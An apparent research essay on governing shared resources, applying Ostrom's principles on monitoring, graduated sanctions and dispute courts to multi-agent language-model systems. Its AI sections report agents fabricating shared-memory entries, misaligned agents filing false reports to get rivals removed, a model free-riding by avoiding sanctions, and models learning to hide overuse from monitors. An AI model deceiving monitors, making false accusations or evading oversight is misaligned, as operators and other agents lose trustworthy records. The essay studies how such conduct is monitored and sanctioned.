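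Johnson argues that agents built on the same language model do not judge independently, because their judgements come from the same source. He does not measure how strongly their errors are correlated. The problem may be worse when a monitor runs on the same model as the agent it watches, since the monitor may accept the same reasoning that led the agent to a mistake. Johnson's protocol for a shared knowledge base lets any qualified agent review a contribution. He hopes this will attract different models, but the protocol does not require them.

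Monitors can also lose their independence by copying one another's answers. The protocol prevents this with sealed votes, which reviewers submit before they can see anyone else's. In Johnson's simulation, sealed votes improved precision (the share of accepted contributions that deserved acceptance) by more than 8 percentage points, more than any other single component did. The full protocol reached 80.7% precision in the harsher of two scenarios, compared with 74.0% for simple majority voting. But the simulated agents followed seven preset types of behaviour. Sealing the votes of real language models would stop them from copying each other but would not change the training they share.

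The protocol also gives more weight to reviewers with a good record, which could make shared errors harder to correct. Each reviewer starts with one point for and one against. It gains a point for when its vote matches the final decision and a point against when it does not, and its score is the share of points in its favour. A reviewer with eight matches and two mismatches scores 9/12, or 0.75. If it then votes against a false claim that all the others accept, its score falls to 9/13, or 0.69, even though it was right. An institution could avoid this by scoring some reviews on cases where it already knows the answer.

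### Records that are wrong

Agents also write notes for themselves and each other, which later agents may treat as a record of what happened. In *Governed Collaborative Memory as Artificial Selection in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Cuadros, Maiga and colleagues (2026) describe a working system in which an automatic memory file contained three false entries, plausible enough to remain until an audit found them. A monitor that relied on such a file could accuse an innocent agent or clear a guilty one, even if its reasoning was sound.

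Conduct rules may miss invented facts. Johnson points out that an agent can follow every procedure and still submit an invented fact, sometimes with an invented source. If reviewers accept the fact, other agents will cite it as established.

Cuadros and colleagues connect the problem to Ostrom's work on shared resources and propose keeping a history of each shared entry, including who wrote it, what evidence supported it and who approved it. A correction replaces the old entry without erasing it, so anyone can see what went wrong. In their system, an agent fabricated something even after these rules were in place, and the operator responded by approving a new rule about when agents should abstain. This is one system with no comparison group, so it does not show how much the method reduces errors. The checking fell to the human operator, who had approved all eight of the system's shared principles.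 Cuadros and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of review can become a bottleneck as the number of entries grows.

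## Communication and graduated sanctions among people

In lasting commons, the first penalty for breaking a rule is often tiny. Some Japanese villages closed their shared forests for part of the year, and their guards would settle a minor breach in return for some sake. Ostrom describes a guard who found about thirty villagers, including the heads of leading households, cutting poles before the forest had opened. They needed the poles to support their vegetables, would have lost the crop by waiting, and thought the headman had set the opening day too late. As a penalty, the village asked them to donate to its school.

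### Why the first penalty is small

Such a penalty can be enough for users who obey a rule as long as they believe most others do, though it would not deter Hardin's herder. The offender learns that somebody noticed, and perhaps that the rule exists, which corrects an honest mistake. The other users learn that cheats get caught, so they can keep obeying without feeling exploited. A larger first fine would add little to either effect.

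A heavy fine could also do harm when someone breaks a rule out of desperation. In *An institutional approach to the study of self-organization and self-governance*, a chapter of *Governing the Commons*, Ostrom notes that people who may not have enough food to survive the year put little value on later returns. The fine is unlikely to deter someone in that position, who may resent it long after the emergency has passed.

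A community without police also has to get the offender to pay. *The rationale and characteristics of sanction systems*, published by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), explains that an offender will pay if he is better off paying and staying than leaving. Suppose a fisher earns 30 a year in the group and could earn 20 elsewhere. If he expects to fish for ten more years, staying is worth 100 more to him than leaving, so he would pay a fine of 50 but leave rather than pay 150. A trawler crew with the same earnings that plans to move on next year would refuse to pay more than 10.

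Small first penalties also protect users from the monitor's mistakes. Suppose a monitor wrongly finds each compliant user guilty in 5% of rounds. A compliant user then has a 54% chance (0.95¹²) of getting through 12 rounds without a false finding, so a community that expels people at the first finding would lose 46% of its compliant users in that time. The table compares this rule with rules that expel people only after more findings, and shows how long each takes to remove a user who cheats in every round and is caught half the time.

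| Expulsion at | Compliant users expelled within 12 rounds | Average rounds to expel the cheat |
|---|---|---|
| First finding | 46% | 2 |
| Second finding | 12% | 4 |
| Third finding | 2% | 6 |

Waiting for the third finding gives the cheat four extra rounds on average but keeps nearly all the compliant users. This works only if the monitor's errors are independent. A monitor that misreads one user's unusual but legitimate habits may make the same mistake three times in a row. The community also has to let old findings lapse, because after 60 rounds about 58% of compliant users would have collected three false findings.

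Van Klingeren and Buskens (2024) compared graduated with strict penalties in a laboratory resource game and found that graduated ones were more effective in the long term. In a simulation by Zosh and colleagues, however, graduated fines emerged only when a central planner could not redistribute the money from fines and the simulated users relied on similarity to make decisions. When policy makers could redistribute the money, they chose harsh penalties instead. Users who voted for representatives managed the resource fairly well without graduated fines.

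### A laboratory commons

In the best-known experiments on communication and punishment, Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992) tested whether people who share a resource could keep an agreement without an outside authority. The title of their paper, *Covenants with and without a Sword*, alludes to the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who thought that agreements were only words unless somebody enforced them.

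Eight players each received 10 or 25 tokens a round and divided them between an outside market and a shared resource. Each token earned 5 cents in the outside market and 23 − 0.25*X* cents in the shared resource, where *X* was the total number of tokens the group put there. *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons* (Ostrom, 1998) compares the choice to dividing a working day between fishing and a factory job at a fixed wage. The net yield is the group's gain over putting all its tokens in the outside market, as a share of the maximum possible gain.

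| Tokens in the resource | Each earns | Group's gain over the outside market | Net yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 14 cents | 324 cents | 100% |
| 64 | 7 cents | 128 cents | 40% |
| 72 | 5 cents | 0 | 0% |

The group earns the most with 36 tokens in the resource, or 4.5 each. If one player then adds another token, that player gains about 7.6 cents, while the other seven lose about 7.9 cents between them. Herders on Hardin's pasture face the same incentive. Selfish players are predicted to keep adding tokens until each has put in 8, for a total of 64. If the other seven have 56 tokens in the resource, a player who adds *x* gains *x*(4 − 0.25*x*) cents, which is highest when *x* is 8.

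Players who could neither talk nor punish did about as badly as predicted, or worse. Ostrom reports an average net yield of 37% with 10 tokens each and −3% with 25. Having more tokens does not change the prediction, but it lets players overshoot much further, because eight people with 25 tokens each can put 200 into the resource.

Ostrom, Walker and Gardner then changed the rules of the 25-token game. In some groups the players could talk, either once or before every round, but they still chose privately and their agreements were not binding. In others, a player could pay a fee to fine someone else. The last column of the table is net of fees and fines.

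| Institution | Net yield | After fees and fines |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 21% |
| Talk once | 55% | 55% |
| Talk before every round | 73% | 73% |
| Imposed fines, no talk | 37% | 9% |
| Talk once, imposed fines | 85% | 67% |
| Talk once, players chose to have fines | 93% | 90% |
| Talk once, players declined fines | 56% | 56% |

(The baseline of 21% is higher than the −3% average, probably because it leaves out the early rounds, when players lost the most.)

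Contrary to standard game theory, players paid to fine others despite the second-order free-rider problem. But when they could not communicate, they punished too much. The fines raised the net yield by 16 points, but the fees and fines cost 28, leaving the group poorer than if it had been unable to punish.

Communication alone more than doubled the baseline yield. It worked even better in the 10-token game. *Appropriate from a Common Pool Resource* (Mestelman et al., 2014) notes that groups that could talk in this game quickly reached nearly the best possible result, while groups with larger endowments improved much less. Fines became useful once players had an agreement to enforce.

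The benefit of letting players choose the fines themselves is less clear. Groups that chose fines ended 23 percentage points higher than groups that talked and had fines imposed, but they may already have been more determined to cooperate. Van Klingeren and Buskens also compared chosen with imposed penalties and found only partial support for an advantage. Talking made a larger difference, as groups with imposed fines reached 67% when they could talk and 9% when they could not.

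### Punishment without an explanation

In the 1992 game, the resource reset at the start of every round. *Lab Experiments for the Study of Social-Ecological Systems* (Janssen et al., 2010) used a resource that players could exhaust. Five people moved figures around a grid on a computer screen and collected tokens worth 2 cents each. New tokens appeared faster where others remained nearby. The grid started with 210 tokens, and a group that harvested carefully could collect about 665 in four minutes.

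Groups that began without talk or punishment emptied the grid in about 90 seconds, and even faster in their second and third attempts. Other groups could exchange text messages before each period, pay one token to take two from another player, or do both. Across 33 groups, being able to talk raised the harvest by about 92 tokens per period, while being able to punish raised it by about 4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

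Talk helped because groups could use their messages to discuss where and when to harvest. A common plan was for everyone to wait for a set time while the tokens multiplied. A punishment conveys much less than a message. A player who suddenly loses two tokens can't tell whether someone objected to how much he took, how fast he moved or where he was harvesting. Punished players slowed down in groups that could talk, but carried on like everyone else in groups that couldn't. Players in the silent groups also said they held back from punishing because they feared retaliation.

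Talk also had a more lasting effect. After three periods with talk alone, groups kept their earnings up for three more periods without it. Groups that could both talk and punish did worse once they lost both, but only if they had used punishment. Janssen and colleagues suggest that punishing people eroded the groups' agreements, but the groups that punished may instead have had weaker agreements to begin with.

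### Moving to a group that punishes

Punishment can leave people better off even without communication if they choose to live under it and have enough time. Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach showed this in 2006 with a public goods game. *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited* (Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues, 2023), a replication, describes their design and results.

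In the original experiment, 84 participants played 30 rounds in seven groups of 12. At the start of each round, every participant joined one of two communities. Each member received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into their community's common fund, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally among its members. Everyone then received another 20 tokens, which members of one community could spend on rewarding or punishing each other. Each token spent on punishment took three from its target.

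At first only 37% of participants joined the community with sanctions, and its members earned less. By the last round, 93% had joined.

| | With sanctions | Without sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| Average contribution, first round | 13.0 | 7.2 |
| Average profit, first round | 39.2 | 44.3 |
| Average contribution, last round | 19.3 | 3.2 |
| Average profit, last round | 51.4 | 41.9 |

The cost of punishment explains why the sanctioning community started badly. Each contributed token adds 0.6 to the group's wealth, so an average contribution of 13.0 would have left each member with 47.8 tokens if nobody had been punished. Members earned only 39.2 in the first round, so punishment destroyed about 8.6 tokens per member. In the last round it destroyed only about 0.2, because almost everyone contributed and little punishment was needed.

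Each token spent on punishment loses the group four tokens, one from the punisher and three from the target. Each token contributed gives the group a net gain of 0.6, so contributions must rise by about 6.7 tokens in total (4 ÷ 0.6) to make up the loss, for example by one token a round for seven rounds. Punishment near the end of a short game cannot make up the loss because too few rounds remain.

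Lo Iacono and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,008 people in seven European cities. The results met all three of their criteria in five of the cities. In Oxford and Warsaw, profits in the sanctioning community were not clearly higher by the last round, and in Oxford only 64% of participants had joined it. The replication is good evidence that people will come to prefer a community with sanctions, but it does not isolate the effect of punishment, because that community also allowed rewards and its members had chosen to join. Researchers have since given language models a similar choice.

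### Punishing the people who cooperate

Players in these games can punish cooperators as well as free-riders. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran the same experiment in 16 cities, with 1,120 undergraduates in total. Groups of four played a public goods game for ten rounds with punishment and ten without. The payoffs resembled those in Gürerk's experiment, but players could not change groups or talk. The table gives the average contribution, out of 20 tokens, in seven of the cities.

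| City | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Seoul | 7.9 | 14.7 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Minsk | 10.5 | 12.9 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

Contributions rose in 11 of the 16 cities, though the evidence was weak in some of them, and showed no significant change in the other five. The cities differed mainly in antisocial punishment, Herrmann and colleagues' term for punishing someone who contributed as much as the punisher or more. It was rare in Boston and Melbourne, but people in Muscat and Athens punished such contributors about as harshly as they punished free-riders. Participants contributed less in cities with more antisocial punishment (correlation −0.90). Groups in Muscat earned less than they would have without the option to punish, because they contributed about the same amount and also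 paid for the punishment.

Revenge probably explains much of this behaviour. Across the cities, people who were punished in one round punished high contributors more in the next. They did not know who had punished them, but a high contributor was a reasonable guess. Some participants may also have disliked anyone who stood out, or resented high contributors for making them look bad.

Antisocial punishment was more common in countries where the rule of law was weaker and people were more tolerant of tax evasion and fare-dodging. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that informal punishment works best alongside sound courts and police, and so may be a poor substitute for them. But the study sampled only one pool of students in each city, and countries with weak and strong courts also differ in many other ways.

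The public goods game also has no rule about how much to contribute. A player who gives 10 tokens may think that is fair, while a neighbour who gives 20 sees a free-rider. In Alanya, each boat has an assigned spot, so a boat in the wrong spot is clearly breaking the rule. When people have agreed on what counts as an offence, they can more easily tell a penalty from an insult.

### Students and villagers

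Most of the people in these experiments were students, who played anonymously for an hour or two and had little to lose. Villagers know each other, expect to keep meeting for decades and may go hungry if the resource fails. A villager therefore has more reason to protect the resource and his reputation, but someone he fines can take revenge in ways that are not possible in a laboratory, such as cutting his nets.

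Punishment in villages is also less often the act of one annoyed person. Boyd, Gintis and Bowles (2010), in *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare*, cite anthropological evidence that people first gossip about an offender, then punish together if most of the group thinks it legitimate. In their model, people signal that they are willing to punish and go ahead only if enough others are willing too. The burden of punishing falls as more people join in, and no one has to bear it all alone. On this view, experiments in which strangers fine each other without talking probably exaggerate how wasteful punishment is in real communities.

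Some field evidence suggests that laboratory behaviour carries over to real commons. Rustagi and Engel's experimental results in Ethiopia matched the condition of the forests there. The six-country monitoring trials reduced overuse without new fines, which fits the finding that people respond to information as well as to penalties.

The evidence from villages is weaker for graduated sanctions themselves. The 2010 review by Cox and colleagues found them among the less well-supported principles. Törbel's fines were severe, and in Maharashtra only the community that applied its graduated sanctions strictly succeeded. Whether a light first penalty works may therefore depend on people's confidence that heavier ones will follow. A field trial could test this by assigning some villages graduated fines and others a single fixed fine, with the same monitoring in both groups.

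## Sanctions on AI agents

Whether graduated sanctions can work on language-model agents depends first on what a penalty can change. A villager who pays a fine has less money and remembers why, but an agent owns nothing and may begin its next task with no record of the last one.

### What a penalty can do to an agent

The threat of a penalty can change an agent's choice in its current task. If an agent is told to earn as many points as possible and that it will lose 40 points for overuse, it can work out that overuse would lower its score. A past penalty can change the agent's later behaviour, either through notes it reads before the next task or through further training. A penalty can also alert the operator that something is wrong. Some penalties, such as a lower limit on requests, restrict the agent whether or not it notices them.

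| Effect of the penalty | What it requires | If the agent keeps no memory |
|---|---|---|
| Changes the current choice | The agent knows the penalty, and its goal counts the loss | Still works |
| Changes later behaviour | Notes the agent will read again, or training on its record | Works only through training |
| Informs the operator | Somebody reads the notice and acts on it | Still works |
| Contains the agent | The system enforces the restriction | Still works |

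Johnson points out that an agent without memory may start a round with no record of being sanctioned in the previous one. He concludes that sanctions on such agents have to work as access controls that the system enforces.

Graduated sanctions can fail to deter an agent that does not remember its earlier penalties. Suppose an agent gains 10 points each time it takes more than its share, and a monitor catches it half the time. The penalty is 4 points for a first offence, 30 for a second and 100 for a third. The average penalty is then 2 points for a first offence, which is less than the gain, and 15 for a second, which is more. An agent that knows its record will stop after its first penalty, but an agent with no memory treats every offence as its first and keeps cheating even as the penalties rise to 100. The larger penalties can deter it only if somebody shows it its record before it chooses.

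Training a model not to overuse a shared resource could change its behavior permanently and in every copy, which no village fine could do. But usually only the developer can retrain a model, and a model that is penalized only when a monitor notices its overuse may learn to hide it.

### Agents that can choose to live with sanctions

In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had language models choose between a community with sanctions and one without, as Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach had done with people. Seven agents played 15 rounds with the same endowments, multiplier of 1.6 and punishments as in the human experiment. Each token spent on a reward gave the recipient one token. The agents could not talk to each other, and the instructions gave them no goal.

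The researchers found that some groups cooperated more over time, some cooperated less, some gave the same amount regardless of what happened, and some alternated between cooperating more and less. In the table, free-riders are agents that gave 5 or fewer of their 20 tokens, and the last four columns are averages over all rounds.

| Model | Pattern | Contribution | Chose sanctions | Free-riders | Payoff |
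|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | Rising | 18.7 | 100% | 0% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Rising | 14.9 | 59% | 0% | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Rising | 14.3 | 98% | 0% | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | Rising | 13.7 | 98% | 0% | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | Unstable | 12.6 | 70% | 30% | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium | Fixed | 11.1 | 100% | 0% | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low | Fixed | 9.3 | 43% | 7% | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | Unstable | 9.2 | 48% | 51% | 43.5 |
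| o1-mini | Falling | 5.4 | 28% | 69% | 39.8 |

The four ordinary models at the top all contributed more than the five reasoning models below them. Not all the reasoning models were free-riders, though. At its low and medium settings, o3-mini mostly gave a fixed, middling amount and did not adapt when giving more would have increased its payoff.

The o1-mini result shows a weakness in voluntary sanctions, because the model that most needed a penalty could avoid it by not joining the sanctioning community. It chose the community without sanctions 72% of the time. One of its explanations was that this community could not enforce cooperation, so contributing nothing would earn the most. In the human experiment, almost everyone eventually joined the sanctioning community because its profits were higher, but o1-mini's agents moved toward the one without sanctions.

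People punished 1.66 times for every reward, while none of the models punished more often than it rewarded, and GPT-4o hardly punished at all. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues doubt that the models understand deterrence. Rewards can still support cooperation. An agent that contributes 20 tokens in a group of seven gets back about 4.6, so it loses about 15.4. If each of the other six gives 3 tokens to anyone who contributes in full, the contributor receives 18, which more than covers the loss. The group loses nothing, because a reward only moves a token from one member to another. But rewards have to continue every round, while a threat of punishment uses no tokens once everyone complies.

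Punishment could also be as wasteful as it was among people. With an average contribution of 12.6, o3-mini's agents at the high setting would have earned about 47.5 tokens a round without any punishment. They earned 37.0, less than the 40 they would have had if none of them had contributed. Because of the cost, o3-mini at this setting and o1-preview were each run only once, but the result suggests that agents can lose more to punishment than they gain from cooperation.

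The experiment can't show whether graduated sanctions work, because the researchers reshuffled the agents' labels every round and nobody could tell a repeat offender from a new one. It also had no comparison group without sanctions, so the table shows which models cooperate when sanctions are available, but not how much the sanctions helped.

Dante's doctoral dissertation, *Behavior in Silico*, recreates the 1992 experiment with language-model agents and reports that they reproduced its central results. This is encouraging, but the models' training data probably included descriptions of the experiment. A second chapter provides a better test by varying the models, prompts, property rights and governance rules, and by adding adversarial agents.

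### Taking the catch back

A sanction can also repair the damage. *Restitution Over Deterrence* (2026) describes a shared fishery in which one adversarial agent, such as a greedy outsider, depleted the fish within two to three rounds despite social pressure from the other agents. The researchers then let the agents vote to sanction an agent, with a majority vote immediately returning that agent's catch to the water. This improved results by 2.7 to 4.3 times across four model families, with eight runs per condition. Expelling the outsider or returning the catch after a delay worked less well.

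The arithmetic of a renewable resource may explain why. For example, GovSim's lake holds 100 tons of fish when full. Four agents could catch their fair share of 10 tons each while an outsider catches 40.

| Response | Left to breed | Stock next month |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 tons | 40 tons |
| Expel the outsider, who keeps the catch | 20 tons | 40 tons |
| Return the catch at the start of the next month | 20 tons | 80 tons |
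| Return the catch at once | 60 tons | 100 tons |

Expelling an agent prevents its next large catch but does not repair the damage from its last one. If the remaining four agents keep taking 10 tons each, they empty the lake the following month. They would have to cut back to 5 tons each just to hold the stock at 40 tons. Returning the fish late does not replace the young they would have produced, and if another harvest happens first, there may be no living stock left to add the returned fish to.

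Immediate return also doesn't depend on the outsider remembering the sanction, fearing the next one or caring what the others think, because each greedy catch goes back into the lake. Two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, partly restrained the outsider through conversation alone, but other groups could not count on the outsider to listen. Restitution may also be easier to agree on than removal. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, agents voted down nearly all laws that named a member for immediate removal.

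The comparison is somewhat biased against deterrence, since an agent set up to be greedy is probably the hardest kind to deter. Restitution is also easier in a simulation than in most real commons, where a fisher, for example, can't put dead fish back. An operator can cancel an agent's unused reservation on a computing cluster and give the time to others, or restore a deleted file from a backup, but can't recover processor time the agent has already used. The operator could deduct that time from the agent's next allocation, but today's users would still have to wait.

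### Agreeing on consequences in advance

Some institutions change the consequences of an action before anyone acts, so nobody has to punish afterwards. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared four such approaches in four games. They told six models to earn as many points as possible for themselves, to test whether the approaches could sustain cooperation among selfish players.

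In this version of the prisoner's dilemma, both players get 2 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets nothing. A player who considers only the current round always does better by defecting. The four mechanisms change this incentive in different ways.

- **Repetition.** The same players meet again with a probability of 80% after each round. If both cooperate until someone defects, and defect from then on, cooperating is worth 10 points on average. Defecting at once is worth 7, made up of 3 in the first round and an expected 4 afterwards.
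- **Reputation.** Players change partners every round but can see how a new partner behaved recently. In a fuller version, they also see how that partner's earlier partners behaved.
- **Mediation.** Players may hand their decision to a mediator whose plan is public. It might cooperate for both if both delegate, and defect for a player who delegates alone. Delegating is then safe, since nobody can exploit it.
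- **Contracts.** Players agree on payments that depend on what they do. Suppose anyone who defects against a cooperator must pay 2 points. The defector then ends up with 1 and the cooperator with 2, so cooperating is better whatever the other player does.

The agents designed the mediators and contracts themselves and voted on which proposal to use. The table gives the average score across all four games, where 0 is what players earn if everyone defects and 1 is what they earn if everyone cooperates. For the last column, the researchers simulated a population of users who gradually switched to the models that earned more. They could not calculate this for reputation.

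| Mechanism | All six models equally common | After users switch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, fuller history | 0.23 | – |
| Reputation, partner's own record | 0.32 | – |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without a mechanism, all the newer models defected almost every time, whether or not they used reasoning. Only the older GPT-4o often cooperated. This complicates the earlier finding that reasoning makes models selfish. Tewolde and colleagues speculate that the newer non-reasoning models also defect because developers now train even these models on written reasoning. The instructions also differed, since these agents were told to maximise their own points and those in *Corrupted by Reasoning* were given no aim.

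Success also depended on the game. The models did best in the prisoner's dilemma, perhaps because it is simple and common in their training data. Their mediators usually made delegation a stable choice in that game and in a trust game, where one player decides whether to invest and the other decides whether to share the proceeds. The mediators were less reliable in a three-player public goods game and in the traveller's dilemma, where two players each name a price and whoever names the lower price gains at the other's expense.

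Contracts suited the public goods game best. In 94% of cases, the proposed contract would have made full cooperation at least as good as any alternative for every player, whatever the others did. Models had more difficulty writing contracts for the traveller's dilemma and the trust game. In the trust game, most models' proposals would have worked 50% to 67% of the time, compared with 83% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

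The Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* suggests that contracts may have done best partly because they are easy to understand. A contract states the consequences of each action, so an agent doesn't have to interpret anyone's past behavior. With reputation, extra information about earlier partners made results worse. The agents even cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the last round than with partners that had no record.

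Reputation worked far better in the study by Ren and colleagues, where agents cooperated more than 80% of the time in every game, than in the study by Tewolde and colleagues. This may be because Ren's agents could refuse to deal with a bad partner again, so an agent with a bad record risked losing all its partners. Tewolde and colleagues assigned partners at random, which removed that penalty. The explanation is only a guess, because the two studies also used different models and instructions.

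Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 1.14 under contracts, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while Claude averaged 0.56. Some models evidently got better terms at others' expense. The simulation enforced every contract perfectly and gave all players transferable points. Real agents would need money or credits from their operators, a record of what each had done, and someone to collect the payment. A contract can cover only the outcomes its authors thought of. None of the four games has a stock that overuse can destroy, so a payment always compensates the victim in full, but in a fishery, paying each neighbour 2 points would not replace the lost fish.

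### When agents abuse the sanctions

Several of these mechanisms assume that somebody knows who broke the rules, but agents that report one another can lie. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) tests this in three simulated settings: social media marketing, competing chatbot services, and a shared fishery. Half the agents were good and half were bad. Some of the bad agents used a model trained on insecure code and bad advice unrelated to the simulations, and others were told to win at all costs.

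At first, any report led to the immediate and permanent removal of the accused agent. In the marketing and chatbot settings, the badly trained agents filed false reports against competitors, though nobody had trained them to do this, and good agents were removed almost as fast as bad ones. In the fishery, the same agents mostly filed accurate reports, probably because removing a heavy harvester left them far more fish than removing a careful one. Agents instructed to win by any means filed many false reports even in the fishery.

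Ye and Steinhardt then tried rules based on each agent's record. The system kept a reliability score for each agent and lowered it by increasing amounts for repeated false reports, which let it distinguish occasional mistakes from systematic abuse. The best version removed good agents at half the rate of the original rule while removing just as many bad ones, although no version was best in every setting.

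This is the most direct evidence so far that escalation helps with language-model agents, but it supports a somewhat different idea from Ostrom's. The loss of credibility for false reports escalated, while the final penalty was still removal. The benefit came from better judgement about which agents to remove and did not depend on agents learning from a mild first penalty. Because the system kept the record, this approach could also work on agents that remember nothing.

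### A ladder of sanctions for agents

Johnson's protocol contains a fuller version of graduated sanctions. An agent that breaks the rules of the shared knowledge base first gets a warning. Further violations bring a limit on how fast it can contribute, then the suspension of privileges such as reviewing, and finally a ban. Coordinated manipulation and abuse of the system count much more heavily than poor content. Johnson makes agents and operators responsible for looking up their current status.

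The middle steps work even if the agent ignores them. If an agent submits 1,000 entries an hour and 5% are false, reviewers face 50 false entries an hour. A limit of 100 entries an hour cuts this to five, even though the agent is no more accurate. At the higher steps, the protocol also notifies the operator, who can pause the agent, fix it and restart it.

Johnson treats broken agents differently from hostile ones. If an agent's errors look random, such as duplicate entries or badly formatted text, the system quarantines it. Its votes count for less and its contributions wait in a low-priority queue, but it does not move up the ladder unless the operator fails to repair it in time. If the errors consistently favour bad content, the system treats the agent as hostile. This distinction may be hard to apply, because a hostile agent could add random mistakes to look broken, and an honest one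 could have a consistent bias from its training.

Johnson states that his simulation never used the graduated sanctions, so the ladder is still only a design. Nobody has yet shown that its steps are in the right order, that quarantine catches the right agents, or that operators respond to the notices.

### Whether graduation still has its human reasons

Among people, a small first penalty reminds an honest offender of the rule. An agent may need reminding too, but this takes so little effort that the institution can put the rule into the agent's instructions before every task instead of waiting for an offence. A light penalty also reassures other users that cheats get caught. None of these experiments measured whether language-model agents become more restrained when they see cheats get caught.

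The operator is more likely than the agent to resent a harsh penalty. A firm whose agent is permanently banned for one software fault may leave, or return with a copy under another name. A mild first penalty gives the firm a reason to stay and time to fix the fault. I think this is a better argument for graduated sanctions than any effect on the agent's own feelings, about which these studies provide no evidence.

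Protection against mistaken findings carries over best to AI agents, and Ye and Steinhardt's results support it. But patience is more dangerous with software, because an agent can repeat an offence thousands of times before anyone reviews the first report, while a villager who cuts wood too early can do only limited damage before the guard returns. An institution can limit the harm by pausing the agent or taking back its excess at once, as long as it can reverse the step if the accusation proves false. It can save lasting penalties for repeated offences.

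A system of graduated sanctions would also need a rule for what counts as a repeat violation. If an operator installs a faulty update on a thousand agents, the monitor may record a thousand violations in a minute. Counting violations by agent would produce a thousand first warnings and no stronger penalty, while counting them by operator would lead straight to a ban for a single mistake. To apply either rule sensibly, someone has to find out whether the violations came from one fault or many, and hear the operator's side before the penalty becomes permanent.

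## Dispute settlement, outside authority and nested levels

Farmers on the plain around Valencia, in eastern Spain, have given accused neighbours a public hearing for centuries. Their water court, the Tribunal de las Aguas, meets every Thursday morning outside the Apostles' Door of the city's cathedral. *Water as a Collective Responsibility* (2024) describes it as Europe's oldest continuing legal court, although its origins are unclear. The court is an example of Ostrom's sixth principle, conflict resolution, and the canals it serves illustrate the seventh and eighth, recognition of the right to organise and nested layers.

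### The water court

The River Turia feeds eight main canals that water about 16,000 hectares. Rain is scarce, and over 80% of the farms are smaller than a hectare. When the river is low, the farmers on a canal take turns, generally from its head to its tail. Each may take as much water as his crops need, as long as he doesn't waste any. A farmer who isn't ready when the water arrives has to wait for the next round.

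The farmers on each of seven canals elect an executive, called a syndic, who must farm land on that canal. According to Ostrom in *Governing the Commons*, a syndic can fine farmers and decide who gets water first in a shortage, so the farmers need protection from him as well as from each other. The seven syndics form a court, which hears complaints against neighbours, guards and syndics. A presiding officer questions the parties, and the court decides at once under the rules of the canal where the dispute arose. That canal's syndic takes no part in the decision, and nobody brings a lawyer.

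Even a simple rule can require a way to settle disputes about how it applies. Ostrom's example is a rule that each irrigator must send one person for one day to clean the canals. A farmer might send a small child, or count four hours as a day. If he gets away with it, others will stop sending their strongest workers, and eventually only children and old people will turn up. A farmer who falls ill on cleaning day may come to think the rule is unfair unless he can explain himself and make up the work later.

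Surviving books of fines from Castellón, a similarly organised district, record 441 fines in 1443 and 499 in 1486. Ostrom estimates that its roughly 1,000 irrigators had about 25,000 chances a year to steal water, and the books list about 200 thefts, or 0.8% of those chances. Even if the guards missed three thefts out of four, the rate would be only 3.2%. Feuds were rare, though in 1486 one irrigator made five accusations of theft and faced 13, and ten of these 18 cases involved members of the same two families. Hearings can't fully explain the low rate of theft, since the guards were also active.

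Other Spanish districts organise their courts differently. Murcia has about 30 canal communities, too many for every syndic to sit, so it draws a new panel by lot each month. Orihuela has a single judge, who tries to get the two sides to agree before he rules.

### Recognition by the state

A local ruling has little force if the loser can persuade the government to overturn it. Valencia belonged to the kingdom of Aragon, whose parliament had won the power to make laws by about 1300 and could limit the king's power to issue them. By the time a more centralised monarchy dominated Spain, the irrigators' autonomy was well established.

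Farmers in Alicante, further south, had less security. They led the building of a large dam in 1594, but the crown took it over in 1739 and didn't return it until 1840. They waited another 25 years for the right to choose their own officials, and lost control again from the Civil War until 1950. Yet in a comparison Ostrom cites, Alicante's farmers were the most efficient of the Spanish irrigators and Valencia's the least, leaving aside the costs of water and administration. Security from outside interference helps users keep control of their rules, but it doesn't ensure that they get the most from their water.

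Self-governed commons can also have ties to outside authorities. In *Las huertas valencianas*, Peris-Albentosa (2015) argues that the standard accounts of Valencia, including Ostrom's, need updating in light of research since the 1980s. He examines, among other themes, how the irrigators' self-government was linked to municipal institutions.

The state can also provide things that users can't easily provide for themselves, such as information and legal status. Around Los Angeles, companies and towns raced to pump groundwater, and nobody knew how much each basin could safely yield or how much the others were taking. Once a dispute went to court, the judge could appoint an expert to find out, with all the parties sharing the cost. In three basins the pumpers then negotiated their own division of the water. In the Philippines, a 1976 law allowed only individuals and "juridical persons" to acquire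 water rights, so nine irrigation societies that shared a dam incorporated their federation in 1978 to let it hold rights in its own name.

### Nested canals and three levels of rules

After the Valencian court has finished its cases, the syndics may hold a second meeting to decide when to start the low-water rules and to deal with problems between canals. For example, suppose two canals normally take 50 units each from a river that carries 100, and a drought cuts the flow to 60. If the upstream canal still takes 50, the downstream farmers get only 10, even if the upstream farmers share their water fairly, obey all their own rules and settle every dispute among themselves. Preventing this requires a rule that covers both canals, such as a limit of 30 units each.

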